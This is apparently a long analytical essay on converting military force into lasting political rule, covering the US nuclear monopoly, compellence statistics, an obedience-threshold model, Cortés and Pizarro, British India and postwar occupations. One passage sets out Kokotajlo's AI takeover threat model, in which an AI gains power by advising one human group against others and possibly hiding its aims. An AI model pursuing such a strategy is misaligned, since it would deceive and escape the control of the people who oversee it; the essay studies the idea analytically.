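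Berlin came closest to a test of force. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into the western half of the city. The United States sent B-29s to Britain and let others think they could carry atomic bombs, although these particular aircraft could not. It also flew food and coal into the city for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have helped deter Soviet pilots from shooting at the transport planes, but the airlift made the blockade pointless.

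The monopoly may therefore have helped to protect what the West already held, but it did not make the Soviet Union leave any territory the Red Army was determined to hold.

### Why there was no ultimatum

One reason was that the bombs could not win the war that an ultimatum might start. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet Union could not strike American cities, but the committee expected that its army could still overrun much of Western Europe after the attack.

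Truman also hated the weapon. On 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the blockade, the defence secretary asked him to give the armed forces physical custody of the bombs (Wellerstein 2025, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, excerpt). Truman replied, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said it was for wiping out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

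But he never ruled out using the bomb. That September he tacitly approved a policy paper, NSC-30, which warned that the slightest Soviet doubt about American willingness to use the bomb might invite aggression. At about the same time, he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to give the order, but would if necessary. So the threat had some credibility as a last resort against a Soviet attack, but much less as a way to obtain elections in Romania.

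General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime atomic project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country could build them. But Groves also believed the American monopoly would last a long time, and anyone who agreed with him had little reason to hurry. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, urged the West to force a settlement with the Soviet Union while the West alone had the bomb.

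The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued in *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946) that only a world government with a monopoly of the most powerful weapons could prevent an atomic war. He wanted the United States and Britain to invite the Soviet Union to join one, and to apply pressure if it refused, even at the risk of war. In a speech in December 1947, he suggested forming an alliance strong enough to tell the Soviet Union to join or be attacked. He was inclined to think Moscow would give way. If it didn't, he thought the world might survive the war, provided it came soon, and emerge with a single government.

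For some years Russell denied ever proposing this. In a 1959 BBC interview he admitted it, and added that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called.

Russell's case is stronger than it sounds today, because he compared a war in 1948 with a much worse one later, when both sides would have large arsenals. That later war has not happened. But he also demanded about the largest concession a state can make. By entering a world government on American terms, the Soviet Union would have given up its independence with only an American promise about what came next. In the formula, both C and r would have been high. Harmon's committee found that H was smaller than the bomb's reputation suggested, which is a further reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would have backed down.

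American officials rejected preventive war for similar reasons. NSC-68, the major strategy paper of April 1950, called it repugnant to many Americans and doubted that an atomic attack would make the Kremlin capitulate. That September the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after a newspaper reported that he was ready to bomb Soviet atomic sites.

Washington never issued the ultimatum, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that owning such a weapon does not automatically make others obey, but weaker evidence about what a more ruthless government could have forced others to do with the same bombs.

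### Counting threats

*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) uses a dataset of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each one, a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force, in words or by moving troops. Some threats came from several states, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. The dataset leaves out demands between states already at war, so it does not cover Hiroshima.

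In this study, a threat counted as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The ultimatum to Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War was a failure by this rule, because Iraq ignored it and the United States and its allies had to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait.

| Comparison | With the nuclear condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
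| Challenger has them and the target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has them, other factors held equal | 29% | 41% |
| Challenger has them, non-nuclear targets only, other factors held equal | 24% | 40% |

When Sechser and Fuhrmann held other factors equal, including conventional strength and what was at stake, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was too small to rule out chance. They found no evidence that the bomb makes threats more effective, even when they took the size of the arsenals into account, allowed up to 99 deaths on the target's side, or accepted partial compliance as success. Their results also do not show that it makes threats less effective.

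Harder demands do not seem to explain the failures of nuclear states. Only 51 per cent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues that states care about most, compared with 72 per cent for other challengers. Several of their failures involved demands that the target could have met with little loss. For example, American threats did not free the embassy hostages in Tehran or the crew of the *Pueblo*, a ship that North Korea had seized.

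Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, explain the pattern by arguing that threats work better if the challenger could seize what it wants, and if carrying out the threat would do it little harm. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. A bomb can destroy a disputed city but cannot capture it intact, and a government that dropped one over a border quarrel would face worldwide outrage.

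The evidence is thinner than the total of 210 threats suggests. Nuclear challengers succeeded only ten times, in seven crises. The data count a joint threat to the Bosnian Serbs in 1994 three times, once each for France, Britain and the United States, and the Soviet threat over Suez in 1956 twice, once for each target. The nuclear success rate includes no American threats from 1945 to 1949, the period most like a technological monopoly over all rivals.

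### Disputes over what to count

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue as Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2013 article. He examined 52 pairs of states from 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He defended the result on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that scholars had long accepted the crisis data he used.

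According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, those data do not measure coercion. About 85 per cent of the crises in the full collection contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew to the Congo in American aircraft to rescue hostages. The data record this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, which had only complained about the operation.

Another contributor to Duck of Minerva objected to using success rates as a measure. If strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and both get their way half the time, their success rates are identical, but the strong states gain three times as much on average. A state with the bomb might use its advantage to ask for more. It might also get concessions before it asks, in which case there would be no threat to count.

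Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, a draft of a paper published in 2026 as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, object to both camps because most of the cases on either side involve a state that had nuclear weapons but did not threaten to use them. Of the 50 threats by nuclear states that they found in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, only six included an explicit or implied nuclear threat. They also did their own search for nuclear compellent threats made since 1945 and found ten. Three plausibly succeeded, against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and China in 1969, when Moscow wanted it to resume border talks. They exclude Berlin in 1948 because they class the American threat there as deterrence.

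They attribute the mixed record to how states get into crises. A government that expects a nuclear threat will usually back out early unless it cares a great deal about the dispute, so the governments that stay in are hard to frighten. The balance of weapons should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, because the target entered the dispute without allowing for it. Their clearest example of a surprise threat succeeding is Japan in 1945.

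A leader with a secret new weapon would be in much the same position, at least the first time. But ten threats are too few to establish a rule, and even the successes are open to argument. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet threat over Suez as a success because Britain and France withdrew, but Downes and Glaser think they very likely withdrew for other reasons.

### When the weaker side wins

Threats sometimes fail because the target expects to do well in the war that follows. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other, judged by population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 71 per cent of them, but its success rate fell steadily:

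| Period | Wars the stronger side won |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% |
| 1950–1998 | 45% |

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight, either through guerrilla war or through what he calls barbarism, the deliberate harming of civilians and prisoners. The stronger side won about 76 per cent of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won just over 63 per cent of the time when one fought directly and the other indirectly. Guerrillas who refuse battle can make a war last until the stronger country tires of it. Weak actors won more often as more of them learned to fight this way.

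The political scientist Andrew Mack had earlier offered a simpler explanation, that the weaker side wins because it is fighting for survival and the stronger side is not. The two explanations overlap, since a guerrilla strategy works only against an enemy that could give up and still survive. Arreguín-Toft's figures concern people who still had weapons and somewhere to hide, so they provide little evidence about a population that a leader has thoroughly disarmed.

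### If the leader did not have to kill

Atomic bombs were few and crude, and nobody could use one on a city without killing thousands of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. If a leader could instead shut down a rival's air force through its software, or send small drones to capture a general in his office, much of the evidence from the nuclear age would be less relevant, and some of it would support the opposite conclusion.

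Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates are the clearest example. They argue that nuclear threats fail because the bomb cannot seize anything and the consequences of using it are too severe for the state making the threat. A weapon that could take the disputed object, or punish a minister without harming his neighbours, would avoid both problems. If they are right, a leader with such a weapon should succeed with threats more often than nuclear states have. Targets would put q much higher because they could easily imagine the leader carrying out its threat.

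Scruples like Truman's would also restrain a leader less. He objected to a weapon that killed women and children, and a president who could disable an army without bloodshed would not have that objection. Russell's ultimatum would have more supporters if refusing it led to a power cut instead of a burned city. The leader could achieve some aims without making a threat. It could stop a rival's AI programme by repeatedly disabling its data centres, which is brute force and needs no one's cooperation.

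Arreguín-Toft's results would weaken too, but how much depends on how well the stronger side can locate its opponents. Guerrillas survive because they are hard to find and because foreign soldiers die looking for them. Drones would remove the danger to soldiers, but finding guerrillas is a harder problem. After 2001 the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan, yet it needed nearly ten years of intelligence work to find Osama bin Laden. Better surveillance might shorten such a search a great deal, though people who know they are being watched also change how they live.

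Precision would help less against a rival that still had nuclear weapons. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional success, but only if it can win while staying below the rival's threshold for nuclear use. The rival can deliberately set that threshold low, so such opportunities should be rare. An attack on the nuclear weapons themselves would probably cross the threshold immediately, even if it killed no one.

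A leader in AI may find it hard to make its threats believable. Everyone could see what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, but an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that there may be no such moment for superintelligent AI, and that rivals may not be able to tell when one side has it. The leader could demonstrate its power, but if it showed that it could switch off a radar network, the network's owner would start looking for the flaw it had exploited. Some capabilities would therefore be more useful for a surprise attack than for a threat.

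Greater precision would not make the leader's promises more believable, and might make them less so. In 1948 Stalin could expect the United States to hesitate before using the bomb again. A country facing a leader that could strike easily, secretly and as often as it liked would have little reason to think that one concession would be the last. The leader might offer guarantees, but its victims could not enforce them.

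Schelling's limit on brute force would also remain. A leader can stop a finance minister from signing anything by arresting him, but the arrest cannot make his staff collect the taxes.

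## How force has been turned into lasting rule

Conquerors have usually been too few to run a conquered country themselves. They needed people to collect taxes, guard roads and report trouble, and most of those people came from the conquered side. Whether obedience becomes authority, as the last of the four claims says, depends largely on why these people cooperate and whether they keep cooperating once the army is out of sight.

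### Why a few can rule many

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising how easily the few govern the many. The governed are always stronger if they act together, so he concluded that government rests on opinion. He meant people's beliefs that a government benefits them, that it has a right to rule, and that property belongs to its owners. A sultan of Egypt might rule his harmless subjects by force, but he still depended on the opinion of the Mamluks, the soldiers who applied that force.

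Hume thought fear was a secondary source of a ruler's power. A tyrant's strength reaches only a short way, so people fear him only because others carry out his orders. The rest of his power must come from what each subject thinks of him or from "the presumed opinion of others". A whole country could therefore obey a ruler whom everyone despises, as long as each person believes the rest are loyal.

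Étienne de La Boétie argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, printed in 1576, that a tyrant is protected by the people who profit from his rule, rather than by guards and sentries. Five or six people close to the ruler profit directly, several hundred profit under them, and thousands more profit under those. La Boétie also thought that time helps the ruler, because the first generation submits to force but later generations obey willingly, having known nothing else. He concluded that people could free themselves without violence, simply by ceasing to serve.

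In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that a ruler needs labour, skills, money, information and police, and gets all of them from people who cooperate. Strikes, boycotts and refusals to carry out orders could therefore cut off the ruler's power, and Sharp listed 198 such methods. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan later found some support for his theory. Among the major resistance campaigns they counted between 1900 and 2006, 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. But they could count a campaign only once it had grown large, so their figures leave out protests that the police quickly broke up.

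Critics think Sharp understated the power of repression. A whole people can easily stop obeying together, but the first person to stop may lose his job, his freedom or his life. Brian Martin, a social scientist sympathetic to nonviolent action, objected in 1989 that Sharp treated rule as a matter of individual consent and neglected the institutions that keep people subordinate. A ruler also might not depend on the people he mistreats. A government that lives on oil pumped by foreign engineers loses little when farmers go on strike, and a conqueror who wants only the land may be glad if its inhabitants leave.

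### A model of obedience

Suppose a ruler can punish k people. Punishment costs a person c, while disobeying an order, such as refusing to pay a tax, gains him b. If m people disobey, and m is larger than k, each of them has a k/m chance of being punished. Disobedience pays if the gain is larger than the expected cost:

b > (k/m) × c, or equivalently m > kc/b

Suppose k is 10,000 and punishment is 20 times as bad as paying the tax, so c = 20b. The threshold is then 200,000 people. If 100,000 refuse, each has a one-in-ten chance of punishment and can expect to lose twice what he gains. If 400,000 refuse, the chance falls to one in 40, and each can expect to lose only half of what he gains.

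A hypothetical ruler of ten million people can punish one in a thousand. Everyone obeys if each person expects fewer than 200,000 others to refuse, and everyone refuses if each expects more. The ruler has the same number of soldiers and prison cells in both cases, and the country moves from one to the other because of news about what other people are going to do.

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers for 16 million people. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the thousands of police and troops waiting for them did not attack. A week later well over 100,000 marched, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened.

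In Beijing in the spring of 1989, crowds at times numbered about a million, but in June the army cleared the streets with rifles and tanks, killing at least several hundred people. A government that shoots people instead of jailing them might raise c from 20b to 200b, and so raise the threshold from 200,000 people to two million. This supports Sharp's critics, because a ruler who is willing to kill and has soldiers who will do it can disperse a crowd too large to be deterred by jail.

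The threshold also depends on who helps the ruler and on what people think of him.

| Change | New threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 200,000 |
| Informers double the number of people the ruler can find and punish | 400,000 |
| Local allies are able to punish 30,000 more people | 800,000 |
| People accept the ruler's authority enough to halve what they gain by refusing | 400,000 |
| The police also punish three in every hundred people who obey | 125,000 |

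Informers help a ruler find people to imprison, and they also make it dangerous for people to ask their neighbours whether they would refuse to obey. As a result, 200,000 people may be ready to refuse without knowing about one another. Informers may also tell the ruler who refused first. Suppose he announces that he will always punish the first 10,000 people who refuse. Anyone who expects to be among them will obey, so the next 10,000 become the first, and they will obey too, until nobody refuses. In theory, such a ruler could control any number of people with 10,000 prison cells, provided that they believe him and know roughly where they would come in the order of refusal.

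Local allies protect a ruler by supplying guards and keeping their own followers from rebelling, but he can be left very exposed if they change sides. Suppose the country has a million adults, 300,000 of whom follow lords allied with the ruler, and ending his rule would take 800,000 people refusing to obey together. The other 700,000 are too few even if they all refuse. If the lords change sides and take their guards with them, the number needed drops to 200,000, and all million adults can join.

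People gain less from disobeying a ruler whose authority they accept. Someone who thinks a tax is fair gets less satisfaction from dodging it, and someone who thinks paying is his duty gets none and may report a neighbour who doesn't pay. The ruler can then reserve his police for the people who are still unwilling.

Careless punishment has the opposite effect. If three in every hundred obedient people are jailed anyway, refusing raises a person's risk of jail by only k/m minus 3 per cent, and the threshold falls to 125,000. Schelling described this as a problem with promises, because a threat works only if obeying it keeps a person safe.

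The model treats k as fixed, but the ruler's guards face the same choice as everyone else. If each soldier expects the others to go home, he has little reason to stay, and k can fall to almost nothing in a day. The model also gives everyone the same b and c, but real populations include some people who will refuse whatever happens to them, and they often show the rest how many would join.

### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

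Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and soon held its emperor prisoner. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning only slightly better than its enemies'. If so, an AI with only a small advantage might take over by advising one group of humans against the others and gradually becoming that group's real ruler.

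In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo calls a takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror offers a better Schelling point than his rivals, meaning a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to. People change rulers when they expect others to do the same, so each victory brings allies for the next battle, and the conqueror can start small.

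Kokotajlo reports that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied native warriors by the final assault on Tenochtitlan. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the invasion would have been impossible without such allies. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They first fought Cortés, then gave him tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, local knowledge, food and a place to retreat to. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

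The allies expected Spain to rule as a dominant city in central Mexico would. Carballo explains that such a city usually taxed the places it defeated but left their politics, religion and economies alone, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct control. The Tlaxcaltecs did keep some autonomy for the rest of the century, partly by presenting themselves to the Spanish king as loyal from the start.

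Disease also helped the Spanish, though historians disagree about how much. Francis Brooks argued that the smallpox of 1520 was a mild outbreak like those in Europe. Robert McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, compared a much wider set of Spanish and native accounts and concluded that it was several times deadlier than in Europe, though it killed fewer than half the population. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, after 80 days in power. A new Aztec ruler normally raided subject towns to show that he was in charge, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no chance to do so. Cortés won the towns over one at a time, often through diplomacy. He wrote that many chieftains were dying and that their people asked him to name replacements, though he was writing to justify himself to the emperor Charles V.

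When critics brought up disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. His best evidence is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who succeeded around the Indian Ocean without help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted strategic ports and did not try to govern the empires behind them.

The fighting gave Spain the Aztec capital but little administration. Garfias and Sellars's *From Conquest to Centralization* describes how the Crown delegated local rule to private individuals through the encomienda, a grant of the right to take labour and tribute from a given population. In return, the holder defended the area, promoted Christianity and collected taxes through the caciques, native leaders who had already been collecting tribute for the Aztecs. The holders kept much of the money and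 had their own militias, but without them the Crown would have had to police the country itself.

The Crown replaced these grants with salaried officials as the danger of revolt declined, which in central Mexico happened largely because disease had killed so many of the people who might have rebelled. Up to 90 per cent of the native population there may have died of disease in a century, and Garfias and Sellars find that direct rule came sooner in districts where the population fell faster. To check that the deaths were the cause, they used tree rings to identify the sequences of drought and rain that bring on epidemics, and got the same result. In Yucatán, where more people survived, the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century.

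The encyclopaedia article *New Spain, the Viceroyalty of* reports no large-scale native rebellion against colonial rule in three centuries, but much pilfering, slow work and rioting against abusive officials. The Spanish were slower to control people who could move away. According to *The Colonial Period*, an article on what is now Argentina, the hunters of the Pampas and Patagonia stayed outside Spanish control throughout. In Mexico, the alliance with local elites weakened when the Crown centralised further in the late eighteenth century. Garfias and Sellars (2018) argue in *When State Building Backfires* that centralisation divided the elites who had kept the peace, allowing peasant revolts to start and spread in the years before independence.

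In Peru, Pizarro gave orders through the captive emperor, then killed him and ruled through Manco Inca, who escaped and rebelled. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, the capital, and his followers drifted away. The Spanish did not gain full control until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

Kokotajlo is right that a conqueror does not need to start out stronger than everyone else combined. But the conquistadors built up their forces by recruiting people who already hated a nearby ruler and did not foresee what would follow. A leader that openly sought to rule the world would give potential allies much clearer warning, although one that hid its aims might repeat Cortés's success.

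### British India

The East India Company, an English trading company, won Bengal in 1757 with about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian. They faced an army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey, but Mir Jafar, one of its commanders, had agreed beforehand to hold his troops back, and powerful Bengali bankers had supported the plot. In 1765, after the Company won another battle, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's revenue. The Company took over a working tax system and for several years left Indian deputies in charge of collection.

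By about 1900 the Indian Civil Service, the top level of the administration, had around 1,000 members, nearly all of them British, for close to 300 million people. The army had about 75,000 British soldiers and 150,000 Indian ones, or 0.75 soldiers per thousand inhabitants (0.25 counting only the British). Nearly a quarter of the population lived under Indian princes, who kept their thrones under British supervision. Elsewhere, Indian clerks, constables, landlords and village headmen did most of the governing.

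Indians had various reasons to cooperate with British rule. A government post brought a salary and a pension, and in Bengal the East India Company had given landlords secure title to their land in return for a fixed tax. Groups that distrusted each other could each prefer British rule to rule by the other. For a long time hardly anyone expected British rule to end, so few people saw any advantage in being the first to defy it.

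In 1857 most of the Bengal Army mutinied. In the model's terms, k fell and the number of rebels rose together, and the British lost Delhi and much of the north. They recovered because the Madras Army stayed almost entirely loyal, most of the princes sided with the British or stayed out, and newly raised Punjabi troops helped retake Delhi. Afterwards the government stopped annexing princely states and kept about one British soldier for every two Indian soldiers.

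Mohandas Gandhi described British rule much as La Boétie might have. "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them," he wrote in 1909. From 1920 he asked Indians to leave government courts, schools and offices, and many did for a time, but most officials stayed at their posts. When his Congress party demanded in August 1942 that Britain quit India, the government arrested the party's leaders at once, jailed more than 60,000 people within months, and used over 50 battalions to put down the rising. The repression worked mainly because Indian police and soldiers still followed orders.

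In February 1946 as many as 20,000 Indian sailors mutinied, and British commanders began to doubt that they could rely on the army in another rising. The mutiny was one of several reasons why Britain left India in 1947. Britain was also deeply in debt after the war, and its new Labour government already favoured independence.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, it still had several million men under arms. Emperor Hirohito announced the decision by radio and sent princes to carry it to the armies overseas, and nearly all the men stopped fighting. The American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, then governed through the existing cabinet and ministries, whose officials carried out instructions from his headquarters. At the end of the year the United States had about five soldiers in Japan for every thousand inhabitants.

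In January 1946 MacArthur warned Washington that putting the emperor on trial might require at least a million troops for an indefinite number of years. He wanted to keep the emperor, so he had a reason to exaggerate, but the warning gives some idea of how many soldiers he thought the emperor's authority saved him. The Japanese were obeying people they had obeyed before the defeat, so MacArthur did not have to persuade them that an American general had a right to command them.

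Hitler was dead and the Allies arrested the last German government, so Germany had no national leader who could order people to obey the occupation. The Allies divided the country into four zones under their own command. They had occupied the whole country, so few Germans could doubt that the war was lost. American officers appointed mayors and relied on the local clerks, engineers and judges who remained. They dismissed many Nazis, but large numbers later returned to their jobs, partly because the country was short of trained people.

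In October 1945 the American army in Germany switched to what Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, calls a police-type occupation. It set up a constabulary with 2.2 members per thousand Germans, about the same ratio of police to population as in the United States fifty years later. Quinlivan judges that this force was entirely adequate for keeping public order and controlling the black market.

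American food and money helped, and so did fear of the Soviet Union, which gave West Germany and Japan a reason to want American troops nearby. The occupiers also offered to leave. West Germany had its own elected government in 1949, and Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952. The political systems the occupiers introduced lasted, but people had accepted them partly because they did not mean permanent foreign rule. By contrast, the East German government needed Soviet tanks to put down an uprising in June 1953, and it fell in 1989 when Moscow would no longer send them.

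### Iraq and Afghanistan

American-led forces took Baghdad in April 2003, three weeks after they invaded Iraq. In May the occupation authority under Paul Bremer barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from public jobs and dissolved the army. The orders removed many of the people who knew how to run the country and put several hundred thousand trained soldiers out of work. Some of them joined the insurgency that followed.

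The United States had the strongest army in the world when it occupied Iraq, but more Iraqis would follow the Shia cleric Ali al-Sistani on who should write the constitution. Sistani had no army and refused to meet Paul Bremer, the head of the occupation authority. In June 2003 he ruled that only elected Iraqis could write the constitution, although the Americans had planned to have appointees draft it. In January 2004 about 100,000 people marched in Baghdad to support his call for elections, and the Americans changed their plans.

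Violence in Iraq fell sharply after 2007, when the United States sent more troops and hired about 100,000 mostly Sunni fighters, many of whom had turned against al-Qaeda. Once American troops had left, the Iraqi government kept few of its promises to these men. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State attacked Mosul with perhaps 1,500 fighters. The Iraqi army listed tens of thousands of soldiers in the area, but many existed only on the payroll, and those who were there fled within days.

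In Afghanistan the United States drove the Taliban from power in late 2001 with air strikes, a few hundred special forces and intelligence officers, and the militias of the Northern Alliance. Militia commanders then became governors and ministers. Foreign donors paid for about three-quarters of public spending, so the government had little need to bargain with taxpayers. In many districts Afghans took their disputes to Taliban courts, which were harsh but quick, and less open to bribery than government courts.

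Foreign troops in Afghanistan peaked in 2011 at about 140,000 for roughly 30 million Afghans, fewer than five per thousand. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, in talks that did not include the Afghan government. From then on, every governor and colonel had to consider how long the others would hold out. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August 2021, and Kabul fell on the 15th. The government nominally had about 300,000 soldiers and police, perhaps four times as many men as the Taliban, but many units had already arranged to surrender, or surrendered once their neighbours had. This collapse fits the model's prediction for when the guards themselves stop expecting one another to obey.

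### Troops per thousand inhabitants

Military planners have tried to calculate how many troops an occupation needs. Quinlivan argued that the number depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas, because most of the troops are there to guard and control ordinary people. He gave these densities, which count police as well as soldiers:

| Operation | Security forces per thousand inhabitants |
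|---|---|
| American constabulary in Germany | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 |
| Punjab, India, mid-1990s | 5.7 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland, over 25 years | about 20 |

James Dobbins, a former American diplomat, and his colleagues at RAND made a similar comparison in *America's Role in Nation-Building* (2003). They found about 20 foreign soldiers per thousand inhabitants in Kosovo and 19 in Bosnia, and that the operations with the fewest troops tended to have the most casualties. Twenty per thousand became a rule of thumb. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan applied it to Iraq in 2003 and got 500,000 foreign troops for 25 million people. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told Congress that occupying Iraq would take several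 hundred thousand. In October 2003, according to StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003), Iraq had six foreign soldiers per thousand inhabitants and Afghanistan had 0.5.

The rule is weaker than its frequent use suggests. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and did not think that enough troops guaranteed success. The military historian John McGrath, in *Troop Density*, argues that the figure of 20 per thousand inhabitants rests on some questionable assumptions. StrategyPage points to African peacekeeping missions that often succeeded with five or fewer per thousand. The occupation of Japan had five per thousand, and no American soldier died in fighting there after the surrender.

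The ratio of soldiers to inhabitants also depends on who is counted and when. Dobbins and his colleagues put the American zone of Germany at about 100 soldiers per thousand inhabitants when the war ended, while Quinlivan's figure of 2.2 covers only the constabulary that came afterwards. Iraq reached 20 per thousand at the height of the American reinforcement in 2007, but only if one includes Iraqi forces, whose quality varied widely. A national average also hides the difference between a quiet province and a city at war.

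Larger samples give mixed results. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since 1945 and found that the outcome closely followed the number of government troops per insurgent, a ratio that Quinlivan had set aside. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. But people tend to join an insurgency that is winning, so a low ratio may be a result of losing as well as a cause. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, drew on 41 counterinsurgency campaigns. A statistical fit to data of this kind put the chance of success at 50 per cent with 16 troops per thousand inhabitants and 75 per cent with 40.

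The number of troops needed may also depend on their strategy. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* reports that foreign armies needed fewer troops when they tried to win people's support than when they relied on coercion. This fits the model, in which acceptance reduces the gain from disobeying. However, armies may have chosen the gentler strategy in places that were easier to hold.

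Ruling the whole world would take a large force even at the low estimates. At 20 per thousand, eight billion people would require 160 million soldiers and police, more than five times the number in all the world's armed forces today. At the density of the German constabulary, they would require about 18 million. No single country could supply either number and keep its own economy running, so the ruler would have to recruit most of them locally unless machines could do the work. Quinlivan found that keeping ten per thousand in a country of one million could require a quarter of the regular infantry battalions in the American army.

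### How far a few cases can be trusted

In the arrangements that lasted, the inhabitants mostly went on taking orders from people they already knew: caciques in Mexico, princes and landlords in India, the emperor's ministers in Japan. In Iraq the occupiers dismissed many such people at the start, then found that Iraqis would obey others, such as Sistani, when they would not obey the occupiers. Working through local leaders does not always produce lasting rule, though. The Americans did so in Afghanistan, where the strongmen stayed loyal only while American money and air support seemed likely to continue.

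The cases therefore give good evidence that a conqueror can rule through intermediaries, but much weaker evidence that the conquered soon accept the conqueror's own right to command. MacArthur relied on Hirohito's authority, and the Company collected taxes in the name of the Mughal emperor. Spain comes closest to gaining acceptance for itself, but obedience had generations to become a habit, and Spanish rule followed one of the worst population collapses in history.

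Another writer could choose other cases. The conquistadors Kokotajlo discusses are famous because they succeeded, and he acknowledges that perhaps a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. The occupations of Germany and Japan differed from that of Iraq in many ways, including wealth, religious divisions, total defeat and the nearness of the Soviet Union. Nobody can tell from three countries which difference mattered most, or whether the occupation of Iraq would have gone differently if its army had been kept intact.

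A world ruler's position would also differ from all of these. The ruler could not win people over by promising to leave, as the Americans did in Japan. But rebels would have no neighbouring country to shelter in. The Taliban's leaders spent much of the war in Pakistan, where the American army could not follow in force.

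## Whether automated force would make human cooperation unnecessary

Cortés needed the Tlaxcaltecs, the East India Company needed its clerks, and MacArthur needed the emperor's ministers. Even a ruler whom everyone hates needs soldiers who will fire when ordered. Any of these people can refuse, and this is one of the oldest limits on rulers. It might disappear if machines could do their work.

Arendt did not think that superior weapons alone had ever kept a government in power. She argued that the gap between a state's arsenal and what a crowd can get, from beer bottles to guns, has always been so wide that improving the state's weapons hardly matters. The state wins only while soldiers and police obey its orders. In Hungary in 1956 they stopped obeying, and within hours the rebels had their weapons. When student protests shook France in May 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his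 generals. Arendt thought he had to win their support with concessions because an order would not have been enough.

In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this. They would remove the human factor and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". In *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an essay on Amor Mundi, the blog of Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center, Roger Berkowitz points out that someone still has to build, program and maintain the machines. But he thinks an electrician can justify that job to himself far more easily than a secret policeman can justify his. Berkowitz also noted that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had stayed in power through unlimited violence. Assad fell in December 2024, when most of his army stopped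 fighting within two weeks.

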